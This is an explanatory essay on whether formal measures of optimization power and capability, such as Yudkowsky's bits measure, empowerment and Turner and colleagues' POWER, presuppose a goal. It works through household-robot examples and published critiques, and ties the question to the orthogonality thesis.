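# Do measures of optimization power and capability presuppose a goal?

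## What the measures measure, and what it means to presuppose a goal

Optimization power and capability are terms from the theory of artificial intelligence for how much an agent can get done. An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings, such as a person, a chess program or a household robot. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have proposed several formal measures of this power. Some start from the agent's goal and calculate how often chance would produce an outcome at least as good. Others average over many possible goals, and a few count the outcomes the agent could bring about, without reference to any goal. The researchers disagree about whether an amount of power means anything without a specified goal.

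### A robot and three objects

Suppose a book, a cup and a sock are lying around a room, and a robot may or may not put them away. By evening each object is either in its place or on the floor, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible results. These eight are the *outcome space*, the set of results that could occur, described at a chosen level of detail. A coarser description would have only two outcomes, tidy and untidy. A finer one would record where on the floor the sock lies, or the position of every air molecule that the robot's motors have warmed. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that an agent can bring order to the things it cares about only by pushing disorder into things it does not care about, such as waste heat. Leaving the air molecules out of the description is therefore already a small judgement about what matters.

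A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better, but doesn't specify how much better. For the robot's owner, for example, more objects in place is always better, whichever objects they are. A *utility function* assigns numbers that also measure how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose two owners, Anna and Ben, share this ordering. For none, one, two and three objects in place, Anna's utilities are 0, 1, 9 and 10, and Ben's are 0, 1, 2 and 10. The robot can work carefully, which puts exactly two objects away for certain, or hastily, which gives an even chance of all three or none. Hasty work has an average utility of 5 for both owners, so careful work is better for Anna, who gets 9 from it, and worse for Ben, who gets 2. The ordering they share therefore can't determine which plan is better. This is why Yudkowsky uses only an ordering to score a result, but asks for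 a utility function to score a plan whose result is uncertain.

The absolute size of a utility has no meaning. If we double all of Anna's utilities and add 5, careful work comes to 23 and hasty work to 15, so her choice stays the same. The relative sizes of the steps between outcomes also stay the same, so going from one object to two still matters eight times as much to Anna as going from two to three. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), an essay that reviews several proposals, concludes that any measure whose value changes under such a rescaling is very questionable.

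The last ingredient is the *reference distribution*, the probabilities that the outcomes would have if the agent were absent or acted at random. Suppose that in one household each object ends up in its place half the time anyway, independently of the others. Each of the eight outcomes then has probability 1/8. In a second household, a parent clears everything away every other evening and otherwise nobody touches the floor, so the fully tidy room has probability 1/2 without any robot. *Optimization power* is the improbability, in bits, of doing at least as well as the agent did, given a preference ordering and a reference distribution. Each bit is a halving of the probability, so when the same robot leaves the same room fully tidy, the result is worth 3 bits in the first household and 1 bit in the second.

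### An outcome, a situation or a skill

Someone who calls the robot powerful may mean that it tidied the room, that it is well placed to do so, or that it is good at this sort of work. The formal measures fall into the same three categories.

Optimization power scores an outcome regardless of how it came about. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected in the comments that wealth and power also let people reach goals that were unlikely beforehand, so it was unclear what distinguished intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with some number of bits in an arbitrary domain. His earlier essay *Optimization* (2008) suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, so that the measure partly reflects how efficiently the agent reached the outcome.

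An untidy floor is just as hard to interpret. The robot may be unable to lift a book, or it may be able to but have nothing in its program that favours tidiness. *Capability* means what an agent can bring about when it tries, as distinct from what it wants, and a single outcome depends on both. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticizes measures of how strongly a system pursues a goal on the same grounds, arguing that they should distinguish a system optimized toward a goal from one with the capacity to reach it.

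If the robot is locked in a cupboard, its arms and software stay the same, but it can do nothing about the floor. Measures of a situation reflect this difference. One of them is POWER, which *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) defines for a state of the environment. It is the reward that the best possible behaviour could collect from that state onwards, normalised and averaged over many reward functions. Because the definition assumes the best possible behaviour, a clumsy robot and a deft one in the same spot have the same POWER if the same actions are open to both.

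Empowerment also describes a situation. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations or states. It too is defined by a maximum rather than by what the agent actually does. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, notes that the pattern of actions that attains this maximum differs from the one an empowerment-driven agent follows. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney also compares situations, in his case positions in a decision tree, by the lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) they make available.

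The line between the agent and its situation is not perfectly sharp. A longer arm is part of the robot, but it also changes what the robot can reach from where it stands. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a physical agent and its environment.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out to capture general skill, defining intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They illustrate this with chess. If the rules changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. A measure of the situation would miss this difference because both players face the same board, and a record of games under the old rules would miss it too.

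Philosophers draw a related distinction between two senses in which an ability can be general: an agent may have it without the opportunity to use it, or it may cover a wide range of circumstances. Kittle argues in *On General and Non-General Abilities* that these vary independently and that writers on free will sometimes confuse them. The robot in the cupboard keeps its ability to tidy the room although it has no opportunity to do so. Whether it could also tidy a ship's cabin in a storm depends on the breadth of its ability, which is what Legg and Hutter want to measure.

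### How much of a goal a measure needs

Yudkowsky's measure requires the agent's own goal, because it ranks outcomes by the preferences of the agent or process under study. For a robot built to tidy, the tidy room in the first household scored 3 bits. For a robot built to strew things about, the same room is the worst of the eight outcomes, so it scores zero, because chance would always have done at least as well. Everyday speech sometimes ties power to the agent's goal too. Tarsney observes that, on one natural understanding, power is the ability to bring about what you yourself desire. But an ordering does not have to be anybody's desire. *Order-theoretic optimization*, an undated introduction to the mathematics of orderings, counts a ball rolling down a hill as optimizing, even though no one there prefers the bottom. In such a case, the person describing the system supplies the ordering.

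Tests and benchmarks need a goal that the measurer chooses. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines capability as what an AI system can do under a stated evaluation protocol, with software engineering as an example. The protocol determines what counts as success, regardless of what the system might otherwise favour. Legg and Hutter write that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence.

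A tester can't explain to a rat what it should aim at, so researchers guide the animal with food. Legg and Hutter similarly guide machines with a reward signal from the environment. In their Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, and always guessing none or always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. The agent's goal is in one sense fixed, since it is always to collect reward, but the tester can choose to reward almost anything. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that a low score may mean that the subject cannot solve the task, or only that it has not worked out what the task is.

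POWER requires a *goal distribution*, a probability distribution over reward or utility functions, rather than a single goal. The choice of distribution still has a large effect on which states have high POWER. Turner and colleagues note that if all the probability is on a reward function that rewards only being in a dead-end state, then that dead end has the highest POWER. Legg and Hutter's measure is partly of this kind, since it combines scores from many environments, each with its own rewards, and so requires a choice of weights.

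*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) examines two measures that presuppose different amounts about goals. Individual power, due to Heitzig and Potham, starts from a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal, it takes the probability that the person would reach it if they were pursuing it, and raises that probability to a fixed exponent. It then adds up the results and takes a logarithm. This doesn't require probabilities for how likely the person is to have each goal. The paper's own measure, goal revelation, does require them, because it is the information that an observer gains, from watching what happens, about which goal the person was pursuing.

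The contrast is smaller than it first appears, because someone has to choose which goals to list, and a plain sum gives each of them equal weight. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that individual power equals, up to a constant, the log-probability of a suitably defined success when all the goals are equally likely.

Empowerment has no goal in its formula. If the robot can reliably leave each of the three objects either in its place or on the floor, it can produce eight distinguishable states, and its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. In the locked cupboard it can produce only one state, so its empowerment is zero. The 3-bit figure happens to equal the tidying robot's optimization power, but here it measures the range of states the robot could have produced, whether tidy, untidy or in between.

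*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes the part of power that needs no goal as the ability to make outcomes different. On that account, POWER and empowerment are two ways of summarizing the range of futures an agent can produce as a single number. Under Tarsney's simplest definition, which uses no such number, one position confers at least as much power as another if every lottery available in the second is also available in the first. This requires no goal, but it gives only a *partial ordering*, a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared. For example, it does not rank a robot that can reach the kitchen but not the bedroom against one that can reach the bedroom but not the kitchen.

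### Whether the ranking moves

A measure can need a goal before it gives any number and still rank agents in the same order whatever the goal is. Consider three robots that receive an instruction about where each object should end up. Robot A gets each object where the instruction says with probability 0.9, and robot B with probability 0.6. Robot C puts each object away with probability 0.99, no matter what the instruction was. Assuming that the objects are independent, the chances of getting all three right are these:

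| Instruction | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in its place | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.970 |
| Everything on the floor | 0.729 | 0.216 | 0.000001 |

Filling in any cell of this table requires naming a target. Yet A beats B for all eight possible targets, so the choice of target doesn't affect their order. The order of A and C changes with the target, because C is better than A at tidying but nearly useless for anything else.

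Robots A and B are *retargetable agents*, meaning their goal can change while the rest of their machinery stays the same. C's goal is built into the way it works, and if all agents were like C, a single ranking of capability would be hard to produce. A goal-free measure has no goal to vary, so agents can't change places in its ranking when the goal changes, but that ranking may or may not agree with success at any particular goal.

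### Why the orthogonality thesis depends on the answer

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sets out his *orthogonality thesis*. He claims that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go together with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent wants for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He allows some weak constraints, such as that a very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motivations.

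Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with every possible agent a point on the graph. To place an agent on this graph, one has to measure its intelligence without first looking at its goals. Stuart Armstrong, defending the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, likewise imagines going through every possible algorithm, looking at its goals and extracting "some measure of their relative intelligences". Separating the axes cleanly therefore seems to require a scale of capability that can be read without knowing the goal. If optimization power is the only scale, the tidying robot and the strewing robot each have a score, but each score refers to a different ordering, and it takes a further argument to show that 3 bits for one is the same level of intelligence as 3 bits for the other.

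A defender of the thesis also cannot rescue it by defining capability as independent of goals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, says the thesis is meant to be true in practice and not by definition.

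## The view that optimization power exists only relative to a preference ordering

Yudkowsky's 2008 measure turns a ranking of outcomes into a number of bits. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and the agent brings about the second best. The first step is to rank the eight. The next is to add up the share of them that are at least as good as the one the agent achieved, which here is two out of eight, or 1/4. The last step is to take the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. The agent therefore scores 2 bits. For an outcome x and a reference distribution p, the general formula is

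OP(x) = −log₂ (total probability, under p, of all outcomes at least as good as x)

If we reverse the ranking, the same outcome becomes the second worst. Seven of the eight outcomes are then at least as good, so the score drops to −log₂(7/8), or about 0.19 bits. If this formula defines optimization power, the amount an agent exerted is undefined until we specify a ranking.

The logarithm keeps the numbers small. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that it would take far more than a trillion random reorderings of the letters in a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. On a log scale, a one-in-a-million result is only 19.9 bits. Logarithms also let us add scores across separate problems. An agent that hits a 1/4 target in one room and a 1/8 target in another has hit a 1/32 target overall, which is 2 + 3 = 5 bits.

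Even this addition depends on the ordering. It works if "at least as good" means at least as good in both rooms. Suppose instead that the owner ranks each room's outcomes from 0 to 7 and cares only about the total. An agent that gets the second-best outcome in both rooms has a total of 12. Six of the 64 combinations do at least that well, so the agent scores 3.4 bits, whereas adding the two rooms' separate scores would give 4.

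### Why improbability needs a ranking

Measuring only how improbable the exact result was, without reference to preferences, can give every possible result the same score. If someone flips a coin thirty times, every string of heads and tails has a probability of about one in a billion, so each would score 30 bits. Each of the eight states in which the robot could leave its three objects, tidy or not, would score 3 bits. A ranking avoids this because it groups each result with everything at least as good, and that group is small only for results near the top of the ranking.

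Yudkowsky also wants the measure to support predictions. In *Meaning & Agency*, Abram Demski (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can predict that they will arrive, though not which turns they will take, because he knows where the friend wants to go and believes she is competent. If he knew only that she was competent, he couldn't predict where the car would end up.

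Part of Yudkowsky's case comes from physics. Entropy measures disorder, or how much is unknown about the exact state of a system, and the second law of thermodynamics prevents total entropy from falling. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed, when nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch into the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty, but the second law requires that bit to go somewhere else, for example into a photon of waste heat that flies off into space. There is then no less disorder in the switch and photon combined, but there is one bit less relative to the preferences of anyone who cares about the switch and not the photon.

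Yudkowsky treats his measure as the negative entropy of a system relative to a preference ordering. It can rise even while physical entropy rises. To someone who does not rank the outcomes, optimization has only moved disorder from one place to another.

He adds that this works only because our preferences divide the world neatly into things we care about and everything else. If somebody's preferences were maximally disordered, so that they cared about the exact state of every photon in no particular pattern, optimization would be futile for them. He compares this, without offering a proof, to theorems showing that thought is useless in a universe without regularities. The second law alone would not stop a machine from turning one known arrangement of particles into another that happened to rank highly, but with no pattern in the preferences, the machine would need something like a complete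 list of which arrangements were good.

Yudkowsky also claims in the essay, less convincingly, that a highly optimized result is strong evidence that an optimizer produced it, because the result would be so surprising otherwise. A reader objected that this depends on what an optimizer would have done. If we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The number of bits measures only how rarely chance matches the result, so the strength of the evidence for an optimizer has to be calculated separately.

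### What would have happened anyway

The formula has a second input, the reference distribution. The simplest version counts every outcome equally, but this gives absurd results. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined a list with one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a vast number in which they break in different ways. If all of these count equally, anything that obeys the laws of physics is an enormously powerful optimizer for an ordering that ranks the first outcome highest. Weighting each outcome by how likely it would be without the agent fixes this.

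Matt MacDermott, who wrote that essay with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, illustrates the weighting with a room-tidying robot. The room ends up either tidy or untidy, and he gives it a 1/2048 probability of ending up tidy without the robot. If he puts the robot in and the room becomes tidy, the robot has exerted −log₂(1/2048) = 11 bits of optimization power. These bits come from his confidence that the room would otherwise stay untidy, not from doubt about the robot. If he became more confident of that and lowered the default probability to 1/4096, the score would rise to 12 bits.

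Yudkowsky thinks people shift the baseline without noticing when they judge artificial intelligence. A solution that a human finds without effort seems likely from the start, so people give it almost no credit, even if a chimpanzee would struggle to find it. He sees this as one reason people say AI has made no progress.

Several critics think the baseline is the weakest part of the measure. Garrett Baker, commenting on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, finds it odd that learning more about how an agent works should make its results less surprising and so, apparently, less optimized. Alex Altair, a researcher working on the theory of optimization, replies that the measure is based on how surprising a result would be if there were no optimizer, which doesn't change as we learn how the optimizer works. Another commenter still objects that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert,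 and that the measure can reflect this only if someone has already worked out how likely a taco is in each place. Working that out is close to answering the question of difficulty that the measure was supposed to answer.

Demski objects that we have to find the agent before we can construct the baseline. In the airport example, the natural baseline is a driver who turns at random at every junction, but the visitor's beliefs don't give him that baseline. He thinks each individual turn could go either way, yet he expects the car to reach the airport on time whichever turns it takes, because he believes the friend is steering it there. To get a driver who wanders at random, he has to forget that the friend is an agent while keeping all his other beliefs about cars and streets. Demski suspects that any precise procedure for doing this would contain an "agency detector". He concludes that the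 measure is useful for checking agents we have already located but doesn't help us locate them.

MacDermott had suggested a partial answer in his exchange with Baker's side, some months before Demski's essay. Anyone who dislikes imagining alternative worlds can run a controlled experiment instead. They put the robot in a messy room and record what happens, then set up the same room again and record what happens without the robot. The second run supplies the baseline without requiring anyone to forget anything.

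This works well for a robot that can be lifted out of the room, although estimating a probability as small as 1/2048 would take thousands of evenings without the robot. It works less well for the friend in the car. If we remove her, the car stays parked, which is a different baseline from a driver who turns at random, and the experiment gives us no way to choose between them. It also doesn't help when we don't know which part of a system to remove, as when someone is looking for an optimizer inside a large computer program. So the controlled experiment removes the need to forget, but somebody still has to say where the agent begins and ends, which is the most important part of Demski's objection.

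One reply to Demski tries to measure optimization without removing the agent. It considers every path the whole system might take, measures how far each path moves up the preference ordering, and compares the actual path with the average. The agent would be present in some of those paths, but the others would outweigh its effect on the average. This still requires a weighting over all possible paths, as its proposer accepts.

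Stuart Armstrong noticed a related difficulty in 2012. A complete description of the world includes whether the agent exists in it. A tidy room with a robot in the corner is then a different outcome from a tidy room without one, and the second can't occur when the robot is there. To compare them, we need a coarser description that leaves out the robot. This is easy for a household robot, but it is hard to say what "the same world apart from the agent" would mean for an agent that reshapes most of its surroundings.

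### Is an ordering enough?

Yudkowsky scores a result using only a preference ordering. In *How to measure optimisation power* (May 2012), Armstrong objects that this captures how hard a solution is to find but not how good it is. He writes that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one, but only slightly better, is "not one to fear". One reader considered this a virtue of the measure, because the problem itself can limit how much better a solution can be. If half of all solutions already achieve 99 percent of the possible value, another hundred bits can add at most one percent.

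Altair goes further and holds that optimization has nothing to do with utility functions. A system optimizes when its state moves up an ordering of possible states. Natural selection does this, and so does gradient descent, the procedure that trains most modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting their internal numbers to reduce error. He thinks utilities become relevant with agents because agents, unlike these two processes, have to weigh risky options.

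His example has five states, A to E, ranked from worst to best. The agent must choose between two gambles. One gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and the other gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. As with careful and hasty work, the ordering doesn't determine which is better.

This division of labour fits cases where a single known result has to be scored, but it is harder to maintain when we want to compare agents. *Order-theoretic optimization*, which also builds its definition on orderings, grants that an ordering can show whether a system is moving up but not which of two systems is optimizing more strongly. That comparison would typically require a probability measure, or even a utility function.

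Bagiński (2024), in *Some problems with ordinal optimization frame*, discusses the difficulties in more detail. The first, which arises even when nothing is left to chance, is that somebody has to decide when to look. Suppose that over five evenings one robot leaves two objects in place every time, while another leaves three, three, three, none and none. The second robot wins if we compare their best or median evenings, but loses if we compare their worst or last ones. Averaging can't settle the matter, because an ordering doesn't include how much each object is worth. Requiring that the state never gets worse is too strict, since it would rule out a robot that empties a cupboard onto the floor in order to rearrange it. One response is to count only the latest state, on the grounds that any lasting value of earlier states will show up in it, but this still requires a choice of when to stop.

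Chance adds a second difficulty. Bagiński compares an agent that achieves the best outcome half the time and the third best otherwise with an agent that achieves the second best 99% of the time and the fourth best otherwise. As with Altair's gambles, an ordering of outcomes can't rank the two agents. We could convert each outcome into bits and take the average, but he argues that we would then be maximizing an expected reward, with bits as the reward.

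The conversion also makes the reference distribution determine something we would expect the owner's preferences to determine. Suppose there are only four outcomes. The table scores them for two households that rank the outcomes the same way but differ in what would happen without an agent.

| Outcome | Default probability, household 1 | Bits | Default probability, household 2 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
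| Best | 1/4 | 2 | 1/16 | 4 |
| Second best | 1/4 | 1 | 1/16 | 3 |
| Third best | 1/4 | 0.42 | 3/8 | 1 |
| Worst | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

In household 1 the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99, so the first is more powerful. In household 2 they average 2.5 and 2.97, so the order flips. The owners' preferences and what each agent achieves are the same in both households. The only difference is how often good outcomes would have happened anyway, which determines how large the step from second best to best appears.

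Armstrong had found the same weakness in 2012. He took eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7. The outcome worth 4 scores 1 bit, the outcome worth 6 scores 2, and the outcome worth 7 scores 3. An even gamble between the 4 and the 7 therefore averages 2 bits, the same as getting the 6 for certain. He then raised the top utility from 7 to ten trillion, which makes the gamble vastly better than the 6. Raising the 6 to just under ten trillion as well makes the certain outcome vastly better than the gamble. Neither change alters the order of the outcomes, so both options still average 2 bits. Armstrong also tried treating every possible gamble as an outcome, with probability spread evenly over the space of gambles. Getting the best outcome for certain is then a single point with probability zero, so its score is infinite.

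Altair could accept all of this, since he never claimed that an ordering is enough for choosing between gambles. But his view provides no ranking of agents whose results are uncertain, and these include nearly all the agents anyone would want to compare.

### Six conditions and what they leave over

If the size of the steps matters, the obvious approach is to build the measure from a utility function, but only the relative sizes of the steps mean anything. Altair once tried dividing the rate at which expected utility changes by the current expected utility. If Anna's expected utility goes from 5 to 9, a simple version of this gives 4/5, but it gives 4/10 if we add 5 to all her utilities, even though that doesn't change her preferences.

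*Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers measuring each utility relative to the worst possible outcome, then calculating the fraction of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The result no longer depends on scale, but it does depend on which outcome is the worst on the list, even if that outcome can never happen. In the household where each object ends up in place half the time, a completely tidy room scores 2 bits under Anna's utilities. Adding an impossible outcome with a utility of −1,000 raises the score to 2.99 bits.

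MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote down exactly what they wanted. Their measure compares the default distribution with the distribution that results from an action, given a utility function, and should meet six conditions:

1. Small changes in the inputs produce small changes in the score.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities also leaves it unchanged.
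4. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. If an agent flips a coin between two actions, it scores the average of their scores, and similarly for any other odds.

They also had a seventh, informal condition, that the measure should be "interesting and not weird". In particular, it shouldn't just restate expected utility.

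Their Proposition 1 shows that a measure satisfies the first six conditions exactly when it equals the action's expected value under the agent's utility function, after that function is shifted so that the default situation has an expected value of zero and scaled by some continuous rule. In the proof, condition 6 implies that an action's score is an average of scores for individual outcomes, and condition 5 implies that those outcome scores rank all gambles in the same order as the utility function does. By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, two functions that rank all gambles in the same order can differ only in scale and by a constant. Condition 4 then fixes the constant.

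The simplest such measure divides the gain in expected utility by the utility gap between two fixed outcomes, here no objects in place and all three in place. The next table applies it to Anna's and Ben's utilities for careful work (two objects in place for certain) and hasty work (all three or none). The default is again that each object ends up in its place half the time.

| Plan | Yudkowsky's measure (average bits) | Rescaled gain, Anna | Rescaled gain, Ben |
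|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful | 1 | 0.40 | −0.04 |
| Hasty | 1.5 | 0 | 0.26 |

Yudkowsky's measure gives the same scores for both owners, and it scores hasty work higher. It also gives an empty room 0.82 bits on average, because good outcomes sometimes happen by chance, so it fails condition 4. The rescaled gain ranks the plans as each owner does. But it gives Anna and Ben no information beyond their own utilities, and its units depend on which two outcomes we chose to set the scale.

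Proposition 1 leaves open the possibility that some utility-based measures are useful. The scaling rule could in principle be more complex than a gap between two outcomes, and one could drop a condition. Conditions 4 and 5 are open to dispute. A reader who wants to maximize income asks why getting a menial job should count as more optimization than robbing someone at gunpoint and getting away with it, just because the job pays better. If optimization power is about difficulty, it shouldn't have to follow expected utility. Altair concluded that utility functions and optimization are both natural concepts, but different ones.

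### Disturbance and description length

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested giving up condition 6. His proposal starts by measuring how much an action disturbs the world, which requires no goal. One way to measure this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The proposal then uses the goal to credit the agent with only the smallest disturbance that would have achieved at least as much expected utility as its action did.

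Suppose that without a robot the room is tidy half the time, and the lamp is on half the time, independently of the room. The owner doesn't care about the lamp. One robot raises the chance of a tidy room to 3/4 and leaves the lamp alone. It disturbs the world by ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼), which is about 0.21 bits. Another robot does the same for the room and independently raises the chance that the lamp is on to 3/4, so it disturbs the world twice as much, by about 0.42 bits. Both robots get credit for only 0.21 bits, because the smallest change that raises the chance of a tidy room to 3/4 leaves the lamp's chances the same. The second robot's other 0.21 bits come from changing the lamp and count as wasted motion.

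If an action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would restore things to where they started. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show that the combined measure meets the first five conditions but fails the sixth, because disturbance doesn't grow in proportion to the change. If the first robot works only on alternate days chosen by coin flip, the chance of a tidy room is 5/8, and the robot scores 0.05 bits instead of the 0.10 that averaging would give. Under Garrabrant's formula, a robot that achieves the best outcome with certainty has an infinite score. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction gives that robot a finite score equal to Yudkowsky's.

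Of the proposals here, Garrabrant's comes closest to separating the amount of power from its direction, but it still needs a goal to determine which part of the disturbance counts. Without the second step, the robot that fiddles with the lamp would count as twice as powerful as the one that leaves it alone, and a robot that made the room messier could score as high as either. The goal also has to be a full utility function or, equivalently, a ranking of all gambles.

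*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021), by the researcher John Wentworth, appears to define optimization without a utility function. Wentworth treats optimizing as shortening the description of the world in a given code. An efficient code gives likely things short descriptions and unlikely things long ones. If a code is designed for a world in which a certain plot probably has a house on it, a pile of lumber on the plot takes more bits to describe than a finished house, so building the house shortens the description of the world.

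A code for describing outcomes takes the place of the goal, and Wentworth shows that every utility function corresponds to such a code. We give each outcome x a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power u(x). The length of its description is then a constant minus u(x), so shortening the expected description by one bit is the same as raising expected utility by one unit. The measure therefore depends on the scale of the utility function. Anna's careful plan has a utility of 9 for her and the hasty one 5, so the careful plan saves 4 more bits than the hasty one. If we double her utilities, it saves 8 more. Wentworth himself notes that any positive multiple of the utility function gives a code that leads to the same choices. His result reinterprets expected utility, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concludes that it gives no useful way to measure optimization power in bits.

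### Comparing agents that want different things

Yudkowsky's bits have a fixed unit, but comparing them across agents with different goals can mislead, because the score depends partly on how many worse outcomes were possible. Armstrong, following a suggestion from Tim Tyler, describes an agent whose only aim is to print the smallest non-negative whole number it can. It prints 0. This scores 33 bits if the printer can print numbers of up to ten digits and 66 bits if it can print up to twenty, although the agent does the same trivial thing in both cases.

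A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* makes the same point with two kinds of puzzle. One is to find the number that gives a certain total when added to another number. The other is to find true and false values that make a long logical formula true, and no known method does this quickly in every case. If the puzzles are set up so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, a pocket calculator that solves the first scores as many bits as a program that solves the second.

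Armstrong accepted some of this. When another reader objected that exhaustive search, which tries every possibility, would get the maximum score, he answered that the score applies to the whole system, including its hardware and the time available. An AI that spends its last year searching and is switched off before it finds anything scores zero. By the same reasoning, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Armstrong didn't consider this a flaw, because he wanted to know how powerful a system is in practice, not what it could do in other circumstances.

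That answer is reasonable if we want to know which systems are having a large effect, but less helpful if we want to know how capable an agent is regardless of its goal. A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asked how an ideal measure should score two retargetable agents that are identical except for their goals, where one has an easy task and succeeds while the other has an impossible task and fails. The reader suggested comparing only agents with the same utility function. The reply was that the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimization power, even if the comparison is unfair. To give the two agents the same score, a measure would also have to take into account how they would do with other goals, for instance by averaging over many of them.

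## The view that power is the average ability to achieve many goals

The simplest way to stop one particular goal from determining the score is to calculate Yudkowsky's measure for every possible ranking of the outcomes and take the average. Suppose there are eight outcomes, all equally likely by default, and an agent brings about one of them. Among all the possible rankings of the eight, that outcome comes first in one eighth, second in another eighth, and so on down to last. In r-th place it scores log₂(8/r) bits by the formula in *Measuring Optimization Power*, so its average score is

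(1/8) × [log₂(8/1) + log₂(8/2) + … + log₂(8/8)] ≈ 1.09 bits

Yudkowsky doesn't make this calculation, but it requires only his formula. Each of the eight outcomes gets 1.09 bits, so a robot that puts all three objects away scores the same as one that never moves. If some outcomes were rarer by default, their average scores would be higher, but only because of their rarity.

The average is useless here because the outcome stays the same while the ranking changes. A capable agent would do something different if it wanted something different. Suppose instead that the agent can bring about any of k outcomes, and always picks the one that the current ranking puts highest:

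| Outcomes the agent can choose from | Average score over all rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 bits |
| 2 | 1.68 bits |
| 4 | 2.34 bits |
| 8 | 3 bits |

Now the average rises with the agent's range of choice, and no ranking gets special treatment.

POWER works on the same principle. Turner and colleagues wanted to test the claim that highly intelligent agents tend to seek power whatever their goals are, so they needed a definition of power that didn't favour any particular goal. They adopt a view from philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For each goal, they calculate how well the best possible behaviour would do, then average the results.

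### A game without a score

The setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model of acting over time. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and at each step the agent chooses an action. The current state and the action determine the probability of each possible next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. Each state has a reward. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so with γ = 1/2 a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

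Turner and colleagues remove the rewards from an environment and keep everything else. In Pac-Man, this means keeping the maze, the ghosts and the rules of movement but dropping the points. Any way of assigning numbers to the possible screens then counts as a goal, and most of these goals are nothing like the original score.

The POWER of a state s, given a goal distribution D, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over reward functions R from D of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

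Here V*(s, γ) is the largest expected discounted total of reward that any policy can achieve under R, starting from s. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into a weighted average reward per step. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

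### A cupboard, a hall and a kitchen

The paper illustrates the definition with three states, drawn as dots and arrows. We can picture them as parts of a house, with no way for the robot to get from one part to another:

- In the locked cupboard, the robot can only stay where it is.
- In the hall, it can stay or step out onto a balcony, but it has to come back in at the next step.
- In the kitchen, it can stay or go through to the living room, and it can also stay there.

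Suppose the reward for each place is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In the cupboard the robot collects the same reward at every step, and that reward averages 1/2, so the cupboard's POWER is 1/2.

From the kitchen, the best policy is to settle in whichever of the two rooms has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the kitchen's POWER is 2/3. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1), which approaches 1 as the number of options grows.

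The hall is more complicated. If the hall pays more than the balcony, the robot should stay in. If the balcony pays more, it should go out at every opportunity, which means being on the balcony at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and in the hall at steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. Either way, it gets the larger of the two rewards at odd steps, averaging 2/3, and the hall's own reward at even steps, averaging 1/2. Each even step counts γ times as much as the odd step before it, so

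POWER(hall) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

With γ = 1/2 this is 0.917/1.5, or about 0.61. For a very impatient robot, only the next step matters, and the hall is almost as good as the kitchen. For a very patient robot, the hall's POWER falls to about 0.58. The hall's POWER lies between the cupboard's and the kitchen's for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

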